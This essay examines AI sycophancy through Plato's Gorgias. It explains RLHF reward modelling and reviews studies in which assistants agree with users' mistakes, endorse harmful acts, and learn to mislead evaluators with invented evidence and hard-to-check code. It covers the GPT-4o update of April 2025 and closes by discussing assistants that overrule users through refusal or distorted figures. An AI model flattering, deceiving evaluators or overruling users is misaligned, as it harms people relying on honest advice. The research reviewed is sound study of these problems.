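The difference between pleasing people and doing them good has become a practical problem for companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT. These companies train their assistants partly on people's approval. One suspected result is sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with users or praise them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Whether approval training is a knack in Plato's sense depends partly on how it works and how it affects an assistant's answers.

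### From people's choices to a reward

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers. They then train it on approval, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

First, people compare answers. For example, someone asks whether a business plan is good, and the model writes two replies. One praises the plan, and the other points out that it omits rent. A rater marks the reply she thinks is better. Raters may be paid workers or ordinary users, and developers collect many thousands of their choices.

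People cannot judge every answer that the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict what they would choose. It gives each answer a number, its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, turns the rewards of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater picks A:

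P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 0.5, its chance is 62%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The reward therefore measures how likely people are to choose an answer, and it tracks accuracy only as far as the raters' choices do.

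### Adjusting the assistant

Next the assistant writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If developers pushed this too far, the assistant would drift into strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let x be a question, y an answer, π the adjusted assistant and π₀ the starting model. Training looks for the π that maximises

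average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the assistant's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those answers of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the assistant answers exactly as the starting model would, and it grows as the two diverge. The weight β (beta) sets the price of diverging. The best possible solution has a simple form:

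π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that the starting model gives a flattering answer to some question 1% of the time and a candid answer 99% of the time, and that the flattering answer earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1), which is e^5, or about 148. The odds were 1 to 99 and are now 148 to 99, so the share of flattering answers goes from 1% to about 60%. The result depends heavily on β:

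| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Final share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The raters in this example prefer flattery only moderately, choosing it 62% of the time, or at odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training with β at 0.1 in effect raises those odds to the tenth power. The same training would amplify a preference for candour just as strongly. If the candid answer had the lead of 0.5 instead, flattering answers would fall from 1% to less than 0.01%.

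Real training may stop well before it reaches the best solution, and answers differ in many ways besides flattery. But the example shows why researchers care about fairly small biases in what raters choose.

### What raters prefer

The first detailed study of those biases came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of the company's datasets of human comparisons. They had the model GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured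 truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model used for the assistant Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. They could not look anything up, and some were presumably just persuaded by the agreeing answer.

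Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to adjust its feedback to whether users liked a piece of writing, and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval training cannot be its only source.

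Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since questioned how much of this preference for agreement is a fault, because an assistant ought to agree when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they examined three collections of human choices between answers, grading both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims.

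Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference for agreeable answers is indeed weaker and less consistent than that account suggests, but training can amplify a weak preference into a large effect. In the Anthropic data, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the pairs in which the two differed. With that figure and β at 0.1, the share of agreeable answers in the worked example would rise from 1% to about 26%. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives about 3%. These estimates are very rough because they treat agreeableness as the only difference between two answers.

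The preference for agreement also appears in some cases where the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The instructions and the choice of raters may explain some of this difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

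### Wrong answers that look right

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they don't notice the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training makes this more common. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check it. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

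Training raised the evaluators' approval in every case, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns below show the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
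| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. The evaluators made more mistakes than before, even though they put in as much effort or slightly more.

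These were small models by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result is less direct than the others because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which matched evaluators' judgements fairly well. When they rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This shows that the problem came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

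### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

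OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

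Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, so training makes flattery rarer. A new signal that scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the candid one is then added with equal weight, while the main signal stays in place. The flattering answer is now 0.2 ahead overall, and with β at 0.1 its share rises from 1% to about 7%.

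OpenAI's account does not show how much each change contributed. The company says it released the update because the automatic tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

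OpenAI therefore relied on user approval twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the resulting model. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would hold back a model over its behaviour even if it did well in trials with users.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Other models besides GPT-4o also take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The study used about 11,600 prompts of three kinds: general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature. In all the Reddit posts, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer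 in 51% of these cases, and they endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time.

The main result is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave a figure of 50%.

The journal version also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. After talking to the sycophantic one, people rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.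 The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

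The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show whether people who consulted a sycophantic assistant ended up worse off than people who consulted nobody. That comparison matters because an assistant can lean towards the user's view and still mention things the user had not thought of.

### A contrary result on decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after chatting with an assistant or without a chat. The standard assistant was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, and its tone was agreeable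 and flattering in all 30 tasks.

In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected that such an assistant would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Instead, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no assistant. In tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant's information outweighed its bias. The bias still mattered, because a version instructed to be more sycophantic lost most of this benefit. Even that version did not drive people further apart than having no assistant.

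This result is compatible with the one from Cheng and colleagues. Few people's self-respect depends on how they split an investment, but someone who has quarrelled with a friend may badly want to hear that he was right. People can also learn more from a chatbot about investments than about a quarrel, because they tell it only their side of the quarrel.

The two studies differ more sharply on what users like. Participants in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The standard assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

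*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. Naveed and Fain compared a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with three versions of it created through written instructions: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. On one set of survey questions, the ordinary model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, the objective version 54.8% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. When a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time, the objective version 81.9% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

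Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed, but the pattern fits the decision experiment. Users seem to rate an assistant lower if it agrees less than current models do, but not much higher if it agrees more. If so, training on approval would tend to keep assistants about as sycophantic as they are now.

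Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails, so at least in these tasks, the less popular assistant did not produce measurably better results. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions, which may or may not have been good for them.

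### Changes after training

The objective version shows that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably by changing a model's instructions. They can also use steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies steering to two openly available models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Before steering, when a user stated an opinion on a philosophical question and offered two answers, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen chose it 84% of the time. Choosing at random would match the user half the time. The study reports that general-purpose steering directions worked about as well as ones made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

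Information about the user can make an assistant more sycophantic. Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or a memory of earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of a user just before the user's question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Adding earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

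### Rewards other than immediate approval

Developers reward answers for following written principles as well as for winning approval. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company rewards answers that follow it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and its models' standing instructions to steer them away from sycophancy. For Claude 2, Anthropic used human judgements of which answers were more helpful, but had an AI model judge which were less harmful.

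A rule against flattery does not guarantee a reward that discourages it, because someone has to turn the rule into a score. To test how this can go wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The effect was modest and came from a single model, the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

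Instructions to the model that scores answers can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations their reward model scored, picking the highest-scoring answers produced less sycophancy than it did without the request.

Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary raters miss. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, several people working without a time limit had established the right answers. But such careful judgement is too expensive for developers to apply to every answer in training. OpenAI has experts spend time with each new model before release, and these experts noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update.

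Some tasks don't need a rater. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, and developers can reward the model for passing. Flattery doesn't help a model pass these checks. But the checks have to be thorough. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding a model when its programs passed two easy tests produced code that fooled people. Automatic tests also can't settle questions such as whether someone should apologise to a friend.

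For questions like that, researchers have proposed asking users to rate the advice after they have seen how it turned out, or showing raters a simulated outcome before they choose. The first method would take weeks or months for many kinds of advice, and a user who has followed several people's suggestions may not know which one led to the result. The second is faster, but it depends on the simulation being accurate.

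## Whether approval training is a knack in Plato's sense

When a Greek cook pleases a diner, the same man has the experience, serves the dish and takes the money. With an AI assistant, these roles are separate. A training procedure adjusts a model until its answers receive more reward, the trained assistant answers people's questions, and the developer decides what to reward, tests the result and sells it. The knack might be the training procedure, the trained assistant or the developer's work.

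The *Gorgias* gives us four features of flattery to look for. Flattery aims at pleasure and ignores what is best, and it has no account of what it does (465a). It also pretends to be an art of care (464c–d) and wins before judges who lack the art it imitates (464d–e). A practice is a knack if it lacks an account of what it does, and its aim makes it flattery. Flattery succeeds because of its disguise and its judges' ignorance.

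### Writers who have made the comparison

Several writers have compared language models with Socrates' opponents, and most of them are writing about the assistant. Of these works, *Plato, Rhetorical Art, ChatGPT, and The Sophist in the Machine* (Hall, 2023) relies most on the *Gorgias*. Hall argues that people who choose their own words also put their souls in order, so a student who lets ChatGPT choose the words may be letting it shape his soul. He says ChatGPT flatters the student by letting him think the choices are his and by telling him what he wants to hear.

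Most of this would apply to a writing machine that nobody had trained on approval. Hall also takes Socrates' rational account to be a clear step-by-step method, but Socrates asks for the cause of each step. By Hall's standard, approval training would be an art because engineers can write down every step of it, but following a recipe would be an art too.

In *Socrates and AI*, written for teachers, Hargadon (2026) calls the sophists "professional flatterers of the mind" and says that students now talk every night to a tireless, free one in the form of an AI assistant. He argues that an assistant that challenged students would teach them better, but that companies competing for users will not make this the default, so a student who wants to be challenged has to ask for it and keep asking.

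In an essay for TIME, Carissa Véliz says that human feedback teaches models to satisfy people's preferences and so makes them more persuasive. She calls the sophists "the bullshitters of that time", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for people who do not care whether what they say is true. She draws on Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates is wise because he knows how little he knows, and does not use the *Gorgias*'s scheme of arts and imitations.

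Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, claim that the spirit of the sophists has returned in AI. They define sophistry as persuasive argument that the speaker knows is, or may well be, unsound. Their example is a program called the lying machine, which stores its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about its audience and uses a theory of human reasoning to predict which bad arguments people will accept. The program works from an explicit account of how to deceive people, but approval training does not require such an account.

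Front Porch Republic's *Cyber-Sophistry, or How ChatGPT Unmasks the Emptiness of AI* (2023) also cites the *Gorgias*. It includes a slangy defence of sophistry as a tool that people can use for good or evil, as Gorgias says of boxing. Another essay, in TIME, compares AI flattery with the way the flatterer in Plutarch, a later Greek writer, imitates a friend's manner.

### Approval and pleasure

Approval differs from pleasure, since a rater can approve of an answer that bores her. Anthropic's raters generally favoured truthful answers, and developers can also ask raters to reward accuracy.

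Asking raters to judge accuracy helps less than we might expect. The boys in Socrates' contest also have to judge a matter of fact, namely who knows which foods are healthy. They go by taste because they have nothing else to go by. A rater who cannot check an answer has a similar problem, although she may go by how convincing it sounds rather than how much she likes it.

Suppose raters care only about accuracy and compare a true answer with a false one that is better argued. They always choose the true answer if they notice the mistake, but choose the false one 70% of the time if they miss it. If they notice the mistake in one comparison out of five, the false answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. Training with β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, would then raise the share of false answers from 1% to about 10%. If the raters noticed half the mistakes, the false answer would win only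 35% of the time, and training would almost eliminate it. Training increases the share of false answers when raters notice fewer than about 29% of the mistakes, and reduces it when they notice more.

Nobody in this example enjoys being told something false. Training can therefore favour bad answers without favouring pleasant ones, and "flattery" is the wrong word for that. The word better suits training on users' thumbs-up ratings. A user who is told that his business plan is brilliant both judges the answer and enjoys it, and his thumbs-up could reflect either the judgment or the enjoyment.

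The procedure makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the score measures. If the score measures whether a proof is correct, correct proofs become more common. The procedure resembles the neutral power that Gorgias claimed to teach, in that the people who choose the reward determine its aim.

### What training remembers

Approval training most resembles a knack in that it lacks an account. The cook remembers what usually happens (501a). Similarly, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that answers like those that scored well become more likely, but it does not record why people preferred those answers. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge, a model tuned in this way selects what to say by "a learned sense of what a reader will accept".

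A reward model is more capable than Socrates' cook because it can score answers that nobody has rated. This makes it more like the Empiricist doctors, except that they recorded recoveries and it learns only from people's choices.

The assistant is a harder case because it can explain its advice. Suppose someone's plan for a café leaves out the rent. An assistant may tell him that rent is due every month whether or not he has customers. This is the sort of account Socrates wants, because it gives a cause and he can question it.

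*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that a model's account of how it reached an answer is another output and may not match what happened. That does not make the remark about rent any less true, but it matters if the user replies that he is sure the plan is sound and the assistant then praises it and explains, just as fluently, why a new café can ignore rent at first. A doctor's account determines what he prescribes, but if the assistant's explanation changes whenever the user's wishes do, those wishes are determining the answer.

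### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for the real cause of an answer inside the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. They copied the model's internal activity from runs without the opinion into runs with it, one layer at a time, to see where the right answer returned. In a small, 32-layer version of Llama 3.1, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17.

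A small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another, carried the opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the false agreement and only slightly worsened the model's answers to ordinary questions. In two other small models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

This causal explanation does some of what we wanted from the doctor's account. It showed the researchers where to intervene, and it also applied to questions without multiple-choice answers, where eight of the ten most influential heads were the same. It has a known limit, because a different group of heads suppresses the correct answer when a user only asks "Are you sure?" *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also studied models that give up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and found a small group of heads that was especially easy to steer.

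Anthropic's "persona vectors" of 2025 explain less. Researchers describe a character trait in words, compare the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it does not, and use the difference to steer the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that earlier work controlled sycophancy in this way. Its own general-purpose directions came from roles such as sceptic and judge. In one model, selected roles had 68% as much effect as a direction made specifically to control sycophancy, and in the other they had 98%. But researchers still have to adjust the strength of the steering for each task, and they do not know whether the two kinds of direction work by the same mechanism.

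*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) objects that this general kind of steering controls sycophancy without explaining why the directions arise. An Empiricist doctor would be content with a remedy that worked. Socrates would say the researchers have a knack for reducing flattery, though they do know more about the model than a cook knows about his diner.

Even a complete explanation of sycophancy would explain only how to please people. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracted a persona vector for sycophancy using a definition that mentions users' satisfaction, praise, agreement and "telling users what they want to hear", but not whether what they hear is good for them. A developer who understood the trait perfectly could increase it as easily as reduce it, like the cook with a full science of taste. Chen and colleagues could recognise harmful agreement because their questions had known answers.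 There is no known answer to whether a particular man should open a café, and ignoring his opinion is not enough to work out what to advise him.

It is also the researchers who have the explanation. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* borrows the example of a cyclist who cannot state the rule by which he balances, although a physicist can. Socrates would say that the cyclist has the knack but not the account, which the physicist has.

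### Flattery offered as help

Plato has Socrates call cookery "flattery disguised as medicine". The charge is fairer to the assistant than to cooks, because people hire cooks to make dinner, whereas the man with the café plan asked for an assessment. A flattering reply looks like an assessment, with reasons and perhaps a minor criticism. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a language model as a "politeness engine" that sounds sincere without being constrained by truth. The participants who rated sycophantic replies higher in quality seem to have been misled by this apparent sincerity.

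The disguise does not always work. The GPT-4o update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, and participants in the decision experiment found an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful. Mild flattery is probably harder to notice. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive it. Later studies of users' ratings have only partly filled this gap, because a user can like a reply less without recognising it as flattery.

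The user is also often a poor judge of the reply. He asked about his café because he did not know whether it would succeed, and he can give the reply a thumbs-up long before he finds out. A paid rater may know no more about cafés, but she has less reason to hope that the plan is good.

The developer's income depends on whether people keep using the assistant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have a reason to keep sycophantic answers because users prefer and trust them. A comment quoted in Neuroscience News says companies could train assistants for people's longer-term development, but that this does "not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics". The incentive is real, but Hargadon goes too far when he says it will inevitably make the machine a sophist. In the studies where users did not prefer an even more sycophantic assistant, the company would have gained nothing by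 adding flattery.

Here is how the four marks apply:

| Mark | Training procedure | Trained assistant | Developer's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at pleasure, not the best | Only if the reward does | Partly, as a result of its training | Partly; it also rewards accuracy and safety |
| Has no account | Yes | Partly; it can explain a subject, but the explanation may not be why it gave the answer | Partly; researchers can explain some sycophancy |
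| Passes for care | No; nobody asks it for advice | Yes, when it presents flattery as help | Sometimes; OpenAI took users' approval as a sign of improvement |
| Wins before an ignorant judge | Often, when raters cannot check answers | Often, when users ask for advice | Partly; experts also test models, but users decide what succeeds |

The training procedure comes closest to a knack in the strict sense, because it improves by experience without any account of why its results please people. But it is flattery only if the reward makes it so. The assistant behaves most like a flatterer, at least when it gives advice. The moral charge applies to the developer, because the developer chooses the reward and can change it.

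### The case against

One objection is that this isn't flattery, because neither a procedure nor a model has intentions. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a sycophant fawns on important people to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests and no concept of advantage. It suggests calling models "complacent" instead. Batzner and colleagues likewise observe that only an agent with motives can be insincere in a calculated way.

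This is a reasonable objection to the English word "sycophant", but Plato's *kolakeia* does not require a plan to deceive. The baker and the cook at 517d–e believe they are looking after people's bodies. On Dow's reading, "aiming at pleasure" describes a job rather than a motive, so it could describe a program too. Still, Socrates says flattery calls for a shrewd and bold person, and a calculation is neither shrewd nor bold. Calling the procedure or the assistant a flatterer is therefore an analogy, though a useful one.

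The objection does not apply to the developer, who does have interests. Cody Turner, in a talk for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, treats AI sycophancy as a vice in Aristotle's sense rather than Plato's. Aristotle distinguishes the obsequious man, who only tries to please, from the flatterer, who hopes to gain by it. An assistant might behave like the obsequious man while the company that sells it resembles the flatterer.

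A better objection is that users are often the right judges of what they want. If someone asks for a friendlier email or a shorter summary, his approval nearly settles whether he got one. Approval training is a sensible way to teach an assistant such things, and it would be silly to call the result flattery. But the café owner wants to know whether his business will survive. He may know best what he is asking for and still be unable to recognise a good answer.

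Users can also ask for candour. A reader commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports tells complaining users, "If you ask for the truth you will get it." Instructions help a good deal, but even Naveed and Fain's objective version was wrong nearly a fifth of the time when a user kept arguing. The people who most need candour, such as Callicles, may also be the least likely to ask for it.

Approval is also evidence of benefit in many tasks. People tend to like a translation they can use or a program that runs, and the standard assistant in the decision experiment improved people's accuracy even though it flattered them. Socrates could accept this, since most dinners people enjoy do them no harm. He objects that the cook would serve a harmful dish just as readily if people liked it. Similarly, we can ask whether an assistant would still mention the rent if the user plainly did not want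 to hear about it. When approval and accuracy diverge, as they did in Wen and colleagues' tests, training on approval favors the answers people like over the accurate ones.

Developers also reward checked results and answers that follow written principles. This is the strongest reply to the charge about aim, because a proof checker feels no pleasure and tests whether a proof is valid. But checking an answer does not teach the assistant to give an account of it. A model that learnt only from correct results would be like the slave doctor, who does not flatter his patients but cannot explain his treatment.

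*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* points out that a proof checker can approve two proofs but cannot determine which is better, or which of two failed attempts came closer. AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs, therefore uses other models to compare sketches of proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons are much like a rater's judgements, and they guide the search, although the checker still has to accept the final proof. There is no checker for the café plan, and the assistant cannot work out whether the plan is good from a written principle such as "do not flatter".

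### What would make it an art

Whether approval training is a knack depends on what Plato requires of an art. On Hulme Kozey's reading, a rational account is enough, so a developer who could explain why each kind of reward produces each kind of answer, and correct the training when it went wrong, would have an art. Research such as that of Chen and colleagues is a step towards such an art. But the developer could use it to flatter people more effectively, so on this reading approval training could become an art without becoming any better for users.

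Woolf and Barney think that an art must also have a good end. On their view, the developer would need an account of what helps users as well as what pleases them, and would have to choose rewards accordingly. Delayed ratings would be better evidence of what helps users than immediate ones, but they would not amount to an account of it, since a café can fail even after good advice.

We can apply the more modest standard for a doctor's account to a single answer. Suppose the café plan predicts monthly income of 5,000 and costs of 3,500, but leaves out rent of 2,000. The apparent profit of 1,500 is then a loss of 500, and savings of 6,000 will run out in a year. An assistant that explains this has said what is wrong and why, and what would prove it mistaken, such as a lower rent or higher sales. If it keeps to that explanation when the user is annoyed, but changes it when he produces a cheaper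 lease, it is doing what Socrates wanted from an art of care, at least for this question. We can see this without fully understanding the assistant's internal workings, just as a patient can question a doctor without knowing how the doctor's brain works.

### An assistant that overrules its users

An assistant can stop aiming to please users without imposing what is good for them when they object. Telling the man that his café will lose money does not overrule him, because he can still open it. Refusing to help with the lease would overrule him, and so would quietly distorting the figures to frighten him off.

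On the evidence we have, that would not be an improvement. An assistant knows only what a user types and hears only one side of a quarrel, so it often knows too little to justify overruling him. Displeasing users is not evidence of helping them either. Users liked Naveed and Fain's objective version less, but it did not significantly improve their emails. Distorting the figures would also bring back the disguise, since the user would think the advice was honest.

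One company's idea of what is good for people would also reach very many users, most of whom had no part in choosing it. The usual objection to paternalism is stronger here than it was against Socrates, who had to persuade one person at a time, and that person could refute him.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) suggests instead that language models should argue with their users by design. This is closer to Socrates' own practice and to that of the free doctor in the *Laws*, because the user can answer back and remains free to disagree. As well as contradicting the user, the assistant has to change its answer when he gives it a good reason, and keep it when he only asks "Are you sure?"
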